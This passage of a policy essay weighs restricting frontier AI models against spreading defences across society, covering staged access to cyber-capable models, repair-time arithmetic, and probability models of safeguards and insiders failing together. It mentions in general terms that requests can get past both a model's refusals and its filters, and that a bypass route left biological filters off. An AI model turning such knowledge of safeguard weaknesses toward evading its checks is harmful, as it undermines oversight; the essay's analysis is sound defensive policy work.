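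Critics think open release helps attackers more than defenders. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts increasingly expected attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term. Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on open-weight models and calls them a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. Few on either side object to releasing harmless models, so the dispute is about the most capable ones.

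The letter is also a commercial document. Much of it concerns competition, costs and American leadership, and many of its signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models. This doesn't make its security argument wrong, but the case for distributed defence doesn't depend on that argument. Backup generators, DNA screening and vaccine stockpiles are worth having whether or not anyone publishes the weights of a frontier model. The 37 firms that founded the Open Secure AI Alliance a few days after the letter take a milder position, saying in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* that the world needs both open and closed models.

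### Who would do the work, and who would pay

A fortress needs a few companies and governments to act. Distributed defence needs thousands of organisations, most of which have other things to do.

| Who | What they would have to do | Why they may do too little |
|---|---|---|
| Software makers | Search their products for flaws, repair them quickly and help users install the repairs | Customers bear much of the loss from a break-in |
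| Hospitals and utilities | Divide their networks, keep offline backups, rehearse recovery | Money and skilled staff are short, and the public shares the loss |
| DNA suppliers | Check every order and every customer | Checks cost money, and a customer can go to a rival that skips them |
| Health agencies | Watch for outbreaks, train staff, stock vaccines and equipment | Voters rarely notice an outbreak that did not happen |
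| Insurers | Charge well-protected clients less and compensate victims | Rare attacks are hard to price, and one attack could hit many clients |
| Police | Trace attackers and bring them to court | Many attackers live abroad |

Whoever pays for a safeguard often gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a water company could spend $1 million on security to prevent $3 million of expected losses, of which only $600,000 would fall on the company. The spending would be worthwhile for the city but a bad investment for the company. Bengio and colleagues likewise argue that organisations underinvest in resilience because its benefits are broad but diffuse. Similarly, AI developers bear only some of the risk they create. Attackers, by contrast, keep what they steal and, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, face fewer barriers than defenders when they automate their work.

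Governments can change these incentives with subsidies, tax credits, purchasing rules, insurance requirements or liability. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that the US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy from DNA suppliers with robust screening. This rule means screening helps suppliers win customers instead of only adding to their costs, but it does not cover buyers without federal money. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give them good reason to secure it. But a small hospital could not pay for a catastrophe, so the rule would work only if the hospital had to carry insurance and the insurer required good security.

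The weakest defenders will probably need public money. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that at least one in five cyber incidents in the previous year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and that the attacker exploited a software vulnerability in about a quarter of those. Many mid-sized firms cannot afford to keep up. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, asks the US government to give small utilities, schools and local governments tested tools and instructions for using them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) also calls for more investment in poorly resourced defenders such as utilities.

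Some firms may save more from resilience than they spend on it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that companies and countries should judge AI by the benefits left after subtracting the cost of accidents and attacks. A late adopter that loses little to such incidents could then overtake an early one that loses a lot. This gives a company a good reason to protect itself, but not to prevent losses that would fall on others.

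Current spending is small. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in seed grants for safeguarding societal systems, and that Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million resilience fund. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes this covers. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. For comparison, Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adapting to climate change rather than limiting it.

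Public spending on cyber defence may fall in the United States. The Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's 2027 budget, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The essay warns that efforts to restrict AI models draw money and attention away from repairing software and infrastructure. The proposed cut is evidence that a government can neglect defence, but it does not show that the government's interest in restricting models was the cause.

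### Harms that nobody can repair

The most serious objection to distributed defence is that society cannot absorb or repair some harms. Unlike a power failure, deaths from a pandemic are irreversible. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some risks could cause permanent damage if left unchecked even briefly, and that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

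Kapoor and Narayanan reply that defenders can still block the later steps of a biological attack, before anyone is infected. Governments could improve DNA screening and track access to dangerous materials. They could also ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with the help of AI, to find gaps in these controls.

The reply answers part of the objection, because defences spread across society can act before harm occurs. However, a single careless supplier can leave a gap, and AI may gradually provide some of the practical know-how that attackers now lack. For the worst biological attacks, the case for distributed defence therefore supports adding it to restrictions on AI, but only weakly supports giving those restrictions up. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reach a similar position in *Beyond the Binary*. They would let developers publish the weights of an advanced model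 only with credible evidence that the risks can be contained, and they also want governments to prepare the public and its institutions.

Such preparations have to be in place before an attack, and often they are not, even in rich countries. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, tried to measure a country's readiness with indicators such as how quickly its organisations install software fixes and how large its medical stockpiles are. In a trial on Australia, they found room for improvement in stockpiles, the screening of biological and chemical purchases, and government cybersecurity. They could not say whether the country was ready overall, because nobody has defined adequate resilience to AI.

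Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have been poor at building resilience. That work requires legislators to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to run early warning systems and get information quickly to the people who need it. They think decades of accumulating procedures and veto points have left the US federal government badly equipped for this, and they call its record so far "underwhelming". Restricting AI companies is more tempting, because the president can do it alone and the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. They would still rather repair ordinary policymaking, and they expect that a government that fails to do so will end up with restrictions that cost more and achieve less. They cite a letter in which members of Congress urged better coordination on cyber risks as an example of federal efforts on resilience, but they did not know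 whether anyone would act on it.

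## The case for giving defenders access first

A country that has neglected its defences needs time to build them, and a fortress strategy can provide some of that time even if it eventually fails. A third position is therefore to use the two strategies in sequence. Developers temporarily restrict a dangerous capability, and defenders use the delay to prepare for when attackers get it too.

Toner argues for giving defenders access first, but she accepts most of the case for a fortress. She rejects only its conclusion, that governments must indefinitely prevent the capability from spreading. She thinks a serious attempt would fail and would take away much of people's freedom.

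### Why the wall cannot last

Her argument relies on two trends in training costs. The best model of the day costs more to train every year, because developers keep using more computing power. But once a developer has trained a model to a given level of skill, matching it quickly becomes cheaper.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. The paper also reports that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that first took $100 million of computing would take $12.5 million two years later and about $1.6 million after four, even if chips did not improve.

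Most attackers would run a model rather than train one, and the cost of running one has followed the same pattern. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the price of reaching a given score on tests of scientific knowledge, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. That price fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. On the science test, the price fell fastest for the highest range of scores, by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest. None of these tests measures hacking or laboratory skill, but if the price of dangerous skills falls in the same way, the newest ones may become cheap the soonest.

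Toner uses a thought experiment to explain what this means for a fortress. Suppose advances in nuclear technology kept reducing how much uranium someone needed for a small nuclear weapon and how far they had to enrich it. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and advanced enrichment plants. As the requirements fell, they would have to watch more people and more equipment. Eventually they would have to scrutinise anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective, since there would be more to track.

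Toner thinks AI is developing differently from nuclear technology. She writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare advanced chips to uranium, but in her view the comparison holds only while a capability is new. She points out that export controls cannot stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

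According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), the evidence on whether the gap between expensive closed models and cheaper open ones is shrinking or widening is sparse and mixed. Toner's argument holds either way because it concerns a fixed level of skill. A wide gap would help defenders, since they could use a much better model than their attackers. Toner expects this to work to some extent in some cases, but even a very good model cannot protect a power plant whose operator has not installed the fix.

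### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer begins when someone can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available, so foreseeing the capability earlier or delaying its spread would lengthen the buffer.

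One way to give defenders more time is to delay the point at which new AI capabilities become openly available. Toner supports limited restrictions for this purpose. She also values the existing practice in which companies keep new frontier models private and openly available equivalents follow months or years later.

The other way to lengthen the buffer is to start it earlier through better forecasting. Some AI companies run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a bioweapon. Toner also cites OpenAI's own assessment of Deep Research, a research tool released in 2025, in which the company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She took this as a clear enough forecast and concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

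Forecasting has an advantage over restriction because defenders can act on a warning without access to the model. Toner's list of things to do in the meantime includes much that needs no AI. Governments could teach the operators of power and water systems what to expect and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. They could also fund vaccines that work against many viruses and stockpile protective equipment. She offers the list as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

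Early access helps defenders more in some fields than in others. A software company can use a model that finds flaws to repair its own code before attackers get access to the model. A hospital cannot protect its patients by getting early access to a model that helps people make pathogens. AI may help with disease monitoring or vaccine research, but someone still has to manufacture and distribute the vaccine. A few months of restricted access therefore help much less in biology, unless governments began preparing earlier.

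Some of the dispute between Toner and advocates of nonproliferation is about words. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to stop the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, but when Toner presses other advocates, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders have time to adapt, which is close to her own view. Advocates who want only a delay also avoid the problem in the uranium example, because they can drop the controls before the controls have to cover everyone.

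### How staged access works

AI companies now use the delay mainly through staged access, giving a new capability to vetted defenders first and to others later. *Asymmetry by Design* proposed a version of this in June 2025, ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It recommends that developers promote models with modest hacking skills to everyone, control who gets more capable ones, and give the most dangerous only to a few defenders. Developers would choose those defenders by considering how much damage an attack on them could do and whether they could keep the model safe.

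Those two criteria can conflict. A water utility may be vital to a city but lack the staff to guard a model with powerful hacking abilities. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that a trusted operator, perhaps a government, could hold the model, attack the utility's systems with permission, and then explain how it got in. The utility would learn about its weaknesses without having the model.

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Anthropic chose companies and foundations whose software others depend on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, because one fix to a widely used program can protect everyone who installs it. Partners could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

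In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says that an attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company expected many other developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's 200 partners are at most about 0.1% of these.

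One way to reach more defenders is to give them a model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product can have Mythos 5 scan code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot tell the model to write an exploit. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which security firms such as Accenture and IBM use OpenAI's models to protect clients who never get access to the models themselves.

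Other defenders need to work with a model directly. The public versions often refuse them because their safeguards block most cyber work, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges. In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three. OpenAI launched its equivalent, Daybreak, in May. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as a more open but still gated alternative to Mythos. Daybreak has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August.

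| Tier | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations that do security work; no default limit on users | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations with experienced professional testers; up to 75 users | Authorised mock attacks; writing exploits |
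| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations with authority to test critical systems; up to 25 users | Mock attacks on systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General models with fewer blocks, for finding flaws, reviewing code and testing repairs |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations doing more advanced authorised work | Models trained for cybersecurity, including exploit writing |

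The checks are stricter for tiers that give more dangerous access. According to the guide to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID and describes the work, and the company aims to answer within two days. For Red Team Access, a testing firm might show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw, and it must also run background checks on its staff. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two weeks, though high demand is slowing reviews. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, and Glasswing's members are moving to this tier.

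Approved users still face limits. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in all three tiers, and keeps its biology safeguards in place. By default, it also retains participants' data to check for misuse.

OpenAI compared its access tiers on requests for advanced hacking help, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits together. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. Blue removes the filters around the general model but not the refusals the model learned in training, so a defender who needs a working exploit has to qualify for Red. Blue may differ much more from the public version on ordinary defensive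 work, which this test did not cover.

Both companies have also begun offering practical help. In September, OpenAI pledged $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to defenders with small budgets, including water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks and volunteers who maintain open-source software. A pilot with MS-ISAC, an organisation that shares warnings among US state and local bodies, combines the models with guided training. By September, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces were approved to use Daybreak. In October, Anthropic (2026) began sending engineers to work on site with operators of critical infrastructure and offered open-source projects free scans. It conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk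 enough.

All this gives the companies a say in which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this a new centre of power in the industry.

### What a few months can buy

The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders use it. In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that companies had released open-weight models with hacking skills "only a few months behind the frontier". Suppose, then, that restricting access keeps frontier hacking skills from attackers for four to seven months, and that defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. After four months, 25 percent of the systems are still exposed, and after seven months, 9 percent. If defenders take six months to fix each half instead, 63 percent are still exposed after four months and 45 percent after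 seven.

In general, the exposed share is one half raised to the power of the wall's length divided by the halving time.

| Time to fix half of what remains | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months | Exposed after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 25% |

Only the ratio of the two times matters, so repairing systems twice as fast helps as much as a wall that lasts twice as long. Defenders who need six months for each halving would need a wall that lasts a year to get down to 25 percent, which the fastest group reaches in four months. A competitor's release can end the wall's protection early, but software makers and the organisations that use their products have more control over how fast they make repairs.

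Measured repair times are nearer the slow end. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life*, which uses data from more than 500 firms, finds that an average organisation takes about 159 days to fix half of its vulnerabilities. At that rate, a four-month wall would leave roughly 60 percent unfixed and a seven-month wall about 40 percent.

Organisations respond faster when they know that criminals are already exploiting a flaw. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, examined how quickly organisations repaired such flaws after the US government publicly listed them. In 2025, 35 percent of the vulnerable instances were still unrepaired after 28 days, up from 27 percent the year before. If repairs had continued at the same pace, only about 1 percent would have been unrepaired after four months. Instead, around 9 percent had no near-term prospect of repair.

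The constant halving time in the example is therefore a simplification. Owners fix the easy cases quickly and may never repair the most difficult systems. Restricting access for longer does little to protect these systems unless someone uses the time to replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

The example also assumes that repairs begin the day the wall goes up, but defenders first have to find the flaws, confirm them and write the fixes. If this takes two months, a four-month wall leaves two months for installing the fixes. When the wall comes down, 50 percent of systems are still exposed in the fast case and 79 percent in the slow one. By June, Anthropic thought checking and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, and it planned to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

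AI can speed up some of this work. Brockman asked a publicly available OpenAI model to examine his personal website. The model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing them, which included moving the site to a different host. But the site was simple, and Brockman, its only owner, could approve every change himself. A hospital has to test each repair on equipment that patients depend on. For defenders like hospitals, the training and on-site engineers that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer may therefore matter more than another month of restricted access.

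A small exposed share can still mean many victims. If a million systems were vulnerable at the start and 9 percent still are, an attacker can choose among 90,000. The delay reduces the damage from attacks that each harm one organisation, but it gives much less protection where a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

Toner admits that very fast progress could defeat the plan. If several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval, she does not "particularly like our chances". The necessary repairs might also be too difficult, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She still thinks that using the available time well is a better aim than clamping down on access.

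The pace of repair matters because unrepaired flaws can accumulate from one model to the next. Suppose that every four months a new model reveals another equally large batch of flaws, and that attackers get an equivalent model four months later. If defenders halve the backlog every two months, the unrepaired flaws at the end of each period level off at about a third of a batch. If halving takes six months, they build up to about 1.7 batches, nearly three times as many as were open when attackers got their first equivalent model.

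## When extra safeguards and extra holders help or hurt

Each organisation that joins a staged-access programme can repair more systems, but it also gives attackers one more place from which to steal or misuse the model. Adding a second safeguard to an existing access point doesn't create that extra risk. Simple probability shows why, and also when a second safeguard adds much less protection than it seems to. Nobody has measured the failure and leak rates for AI, so the rates used here are illustrative unless a named source supplies them.

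### Adding barriers and adding holders

Suppose an attacker has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, so that one failure makes the others no more likely, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). A fourth such safeguard would reduce this to 0.01 percent.

Suppose that several organisations each hold a copy of a model's weights, and that each has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in any year. The weights stay secret only if no holder leaks them. With n holders, the probability that they stay secret for a year is 0.98 to the power n, which is 98 percent for one holder, about 36 percent for 50 and about 2 percent for 200. For 50 holders to be as safe together as one, each would have to cut its yearly risk from 2 percent to about 0.04 percent.

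A secret is more likely to hold over a shorter period. At the same leak rate, the chance of keeping it for four months is about 71 percent with 50 holders and about 26 percent with 200. A company that wants only a few months' delay can therefore tolerate more holders than a government that wants to contain a capability permanently.

Project Glasswing's partners use Mythos Preview as a service and do not hold its weights, so these sums do not describe the risk from them. A developer that wants to help many defenders takes much less risk by adding users, whose accounts it can close, than by handing out copies of the weights.

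### Failures with a shared cause

In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight and broke up. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that the guidance computer had produced a number too large for it to handle, so it shut down and passed control to a backup. The backup was identical, so it ran into the same problem and shut down a few milliseconds later.

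Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The model divides each safeguard's failures into those that affect it alone and a fraction, beta (β), that disable all the safeguards at once. If each safeguard fails with probability Q, the probability that all n of them fail is roughly

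βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

With Q and β both at 10 percent, the shared part is 1 percent. The three safeguards also fail together by coincidence about 0.07 percent of the time. In total, all three fail together about 1.1 percent of the time, roughly ten times the 0.1 percent for independent safeguards.

| Safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | No shared failures | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
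|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Adding safeguards cannot bring the total below the shared part. In the last column, a fourth safeguard barely lowers the total, but halving the shared fraction would bring the total for three safeguards down to about 0.6 percent.

Rausand and Lundteigen report that an international safety standard puts this fraction between 1 and 10 percent for industrial sensors, though they add that the scores behind the range seem somewhat arbitrary. The fraction could be much higher for safeguards against misuse, because people try to defeat them, while nobody is trying to defeat most industrial sensors.

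The model is also crude because, as the US nuclear regulator (the NRC) points out, it ignores causes that disable some safeguards but not others, though it can still be useful when data are scarce. The NRC's more detailed formulas allow for these partial failures. If half of each safeguard's shared failures disabled all three safeguards and the other half disabled only that safeguard and one other, the chance of all three failing would be about 0.6 percent instead of 1.1 percent.

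Dung and Mai (2025) use similar arithmetic in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* for techniques meant to stop AI systems from causing harm on their own. They compare one technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, they fail ten times as often as the single technique. In the beta-factor model, a shared fraction of 10 percent is enough to make the ten no better than the single technique.

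Shared causes have the opposite effect on a secret with many holders. Suppose half of each holder's 2 percent risk came from an event that would hit all of them, such as an attack on software they all use. Fifty holders would then keep the secret for a year about 60 percent of the time instead of 36 percent, because more of the leaks would happen together and one leak is enough to end the secrecy.

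### One attacker, several barriers

The attacker's skill can be a shared cause of safeguard failures. Suppose 90 percent of attackers are amateurs, who get past any one safeguard 1 percent of the time, while the rest are experts, who succeed 91 percent of the time. Averaged over all attackers, each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. But an expert gets past three safeguards in a row about 75 percent of the time, so about 7.5 percent of all attackers succeed. A company that tested each safeguard separately and multiplied the failure rates would expect 0.1 percent to succeed.

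One of the main objections in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) is that one very secure layer may be better than many mediocre ones against a capable attacker. No number of ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs will stop a state's hackers if the hackers know of flaws that nobody else does. An intelligent attacker can also probe every layer and use the weakest point of each.

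OscarD also argues that extra layers make a system harder to understand, which can hide mistakes and give attackers more to attack. A small team may achieve more by concentrating on one layer, and some layers are much better value than others. OscarD suggests that faster testing and approval of vaccines might have been a better investment early in the Covid pandemic than several other measures.

A reader objected that engineers use several barriers because even a good one can fail, and that this is no reason to accept weaker ones. OscarD replied that limited budgets force a choice. Both points are compatible with the arithmetic. Adding a safeguard can't make an attack easier if the safeguards are free and don't interfere with one another, but it can weaken the overall protection if the money for it comes from an existing safeguard.

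### Whose effort decides the result

The effect of the number of participants depends on the task. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three kinds of collective protection. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies them to computer systems and illustrates them with city walls. Under total effort, one wall protects the city, and its strength depends on the sum of everyone's work. Under weakest link, the wall is only as good as its lowest point. Under best effort, which Varian calls "best shot", the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

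| Task | Whose effort decides | What more participants do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights secret | Weakest link: the least careful holder | Make a leak more likely |
| Finding a flaw | Best effort: the most successful searcher | Make discovery more likely |
| Patching shared software | Best effort to write the fix, total effort to install it | Improve the chance of a good fix; each installation removes a target |
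| Containing an outbreak | Mostly total effort | Slow the spread as more people take precautions |

Real tasks often mix the three. Across a country, the benefit of installing a fix depends on total effort, since each hospital that installs it is one fewer easy victim. Within one hospital's network, it can depend on the weakest link, if a single unrepaired machine lets an intruder reach the rest. An outbreak can die out before everyone is immune (herd immunity), so containing one does not depend on the least careful person. Attackers also look for flaws, so more searchers do not always help defenders.

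Some parts of distributed defence, like a secret with many holders, fail if any one party fails. If each of five DNA suppliers wrongly accepts a dangerous order 10 percent of the time, an attacker who tries all five has about a 41 percent chance of getting it, assuming their checks are independent. Adding suppliers raises that chance, unless a supplier that refuses an order also warns the others. Adding a later barrier, such as a laboratory that detects the outbreak, still helps.

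Varian also models how much effort people choose to make. When reliability depends on total effort, the participant with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and the others free ride. When it depends on the weakest link, the participant with the least to gain relative to cost sets everyone's level of effort, because nobody benefits from exceeding it. A larger group is more likely to include both someone with low costs and someone with high costs, so adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

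Varian finds that the number of participants makes no difference to a weakest-link system if they are all alike, because in his model the lowest effort determines the system's reliability. The calculation in which 50 equally careful holders are far worse than one differs because it gives each holder a separate chance of bad luck. Strict security rules can deal with careless holders, but only having fewer holders or lowering each one's risk can deal with bad luck.

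The rules should also depend on the type of system. In a total-effort system, Varian would fine the participant who can prevent failure at the lowest cost. In a weakest-link system, he finds that making people pay for the damage they cause does not generally produce enough care, so a court or regulator has to set a standard and hold liable those who fall below it. For companies that hold dangerous weights, this favours a required level of protection, such as one of RAND's security levels, over liability alone.

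Hirshleifer explained the weakest link with an island where each resident builds part of the sea wall, and the sea comes in over the lowest part and floods everyone. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a resident can build a dyke all the way round their own land. On his square island with two owners, separate protection takes five lengths of dyke instead of four, but the careful owner no longer depends on the careless one. Holders of the same model weights have no such option, because a leak from one defeats the precautions of all the others. Any separate protection has to be for the possible victims, such as a hospital that keeps backups offline.

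### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. Guards partly serve as backups for one another, but each new guard could also be an insider who helps the attackers. An insider can disable the other guards' protection, much as an exploding aircraft engine can destroy the other engines.

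Downer gives a simple version of the engine example. Each engine has a 10 percent chance of failing during a flight, one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and any one working engine can keep it in the air. The chance of disaster is 10 percent with one engine, about 2.8 percent with two, 3.0 percent with three and 3.9 percent with four. The second engine is a valuable backup, but for each engine after that, the extra risk of an explosion outweighs the benefit. Boeing used this kind of analysis, with very different probabilities, to argue that two engines were safer for its 777.

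Sagan's next concern is shirking, when people take less care because they expect others to do the job. Norman (2004) gives a possible example in *With safety and security, more can be less*. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, yet it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. He adds that conscientious workers bypass safeguards that get in their way, for instance by propping open a locked door. AI researchers could likewise bypass a safeguard that slows them down.

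Backups can also encourage people to take more risks. Sagan's article, quoted at length in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, applies this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Two rubber seals protected a joint in its booster rocket. Managers who had wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold had weakened both. Others attribute the decision to pressure to launch or to NASA's habit of accepting known problems. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it released a riskier model because it trusted a filter that had the same weaknesses as the model's own refusals.

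Critics accepted that these things can happen but questioned how much they matter. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much Sagan's result on shirking depends on the assumed drop in effectiveness with each added guard. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If one effective guard is enough, total protection peaks at 84 percent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added. Protection then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines only slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100 percent and stays there for any realistic number of guards.

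Bunn also mentions ways that having more guards can help. Some guards at US nuclear plants expected to be hopelessly outgunned and said they would probably run away, but they might fight if they had enough colleagues. A single traitor is a serious threat in a force of five guards but may make little difference in a force of 20. But a facility that hires in a hurry may check its recruits less thoroughly, which supports Sagan's argument.

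A larger force can also require two people for any critical action, which puts a second barrier in front of each insider without reducing the number of staff. Suppose 100 employees can each copy a model's weights alone, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least one is willing is about 9.5 percent. If copying takes two people, the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.5 percent, if they decide independently and nobody can trick or coerce a colleague into helping.

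*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Insiders could make extra hiring counterproductive, and shirking made that effect worse, but overconfidence alone did not cause it. In one version of the model, managers respond to falling security by hiring more guards, but their capacity to supervise them stays fixed, so infiltrators become more common as the force grows. The simulation is a good argument for expanding supervision along with staff, but it cannot show that real facilities have too many guards.

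Two other replies questioned the argument more broadly. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that an earlier article in the same journal overemphasised the pitfalls of backups. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considers redundancy as Sagan discusses it largely irrelevant to nuclear security. One difficulty is that a guard is not necessarily a backup in the engineering sense, since one guard may be unable to stop an attack.

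### Different safeguards, tested together

The best answer to both Sagan and the critics of defence in depth is to choose safeguards that fail for different reasons, and then to test them. Suppose a company has two safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time, and a tenth of those failures are shared. An attack gets past both about 1.8 percent of the time. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind reduces this to 1.1 percent. If the company instead adds a much weaker one that fails 30 percent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, the rate falls to about 0.5 percent. Dung and Mai likewise argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the others.

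Combining safeguards from the two strategies helps against misuse of AI because they can fail for different reasons. A cleverly worded request may get past both a model's refusals and the filters around it, but the wording makes no difference to a DNA supplier's check. However, having many defenders does not guarantee that their safeguards differ. If a thousand hospitals use the same remote-access program, one flaw can expose them all, and DNA suppliers that rely on the same list of dangerous sequences will all miss a sequence that is not on it.

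Backups with deliberately different designs can still fail together. In experiments Downer reports, they were safer than identical backups but less safe than full independence would predict. The NRC records that pumps with different kinds of drive failed at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998 because both had similar packing. Backups can also fail together because the same people maintain them. On a Lockheed airliner, the same maintenance staff had left the sealing rings out of the oil lines of all three engines. Rausand and Lundteigen therefore recommend separating safeguards and simplifying the design as well as varying the equipment.

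Testing matters because a backup can fail long before anyone needs it. If each test finds every fault, testing two identical safeguards twice as often halves the risk from undetected shared failures and cuts the risk from separate ones to a quarter, according to a formula from Rausand and Lundteigen. Regularly sending a harmless test request by the route that Anthropic's contractors used could have revealed much sooner that the biological filters were off.

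Testers also need to attack the safeguards together, since testing each one separately cannot reveal a shared weakness or a skilled attacker's advantage. US nuclear facilities already hold mock attacks with equipment similar to laser tag. Bunn recommends using these exercises to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance, and having teams independent of the guards design them. The guards know when a test is happening, which makes it less realistic, but the exercises have still exposed weaknesses that facilities then dealt with.

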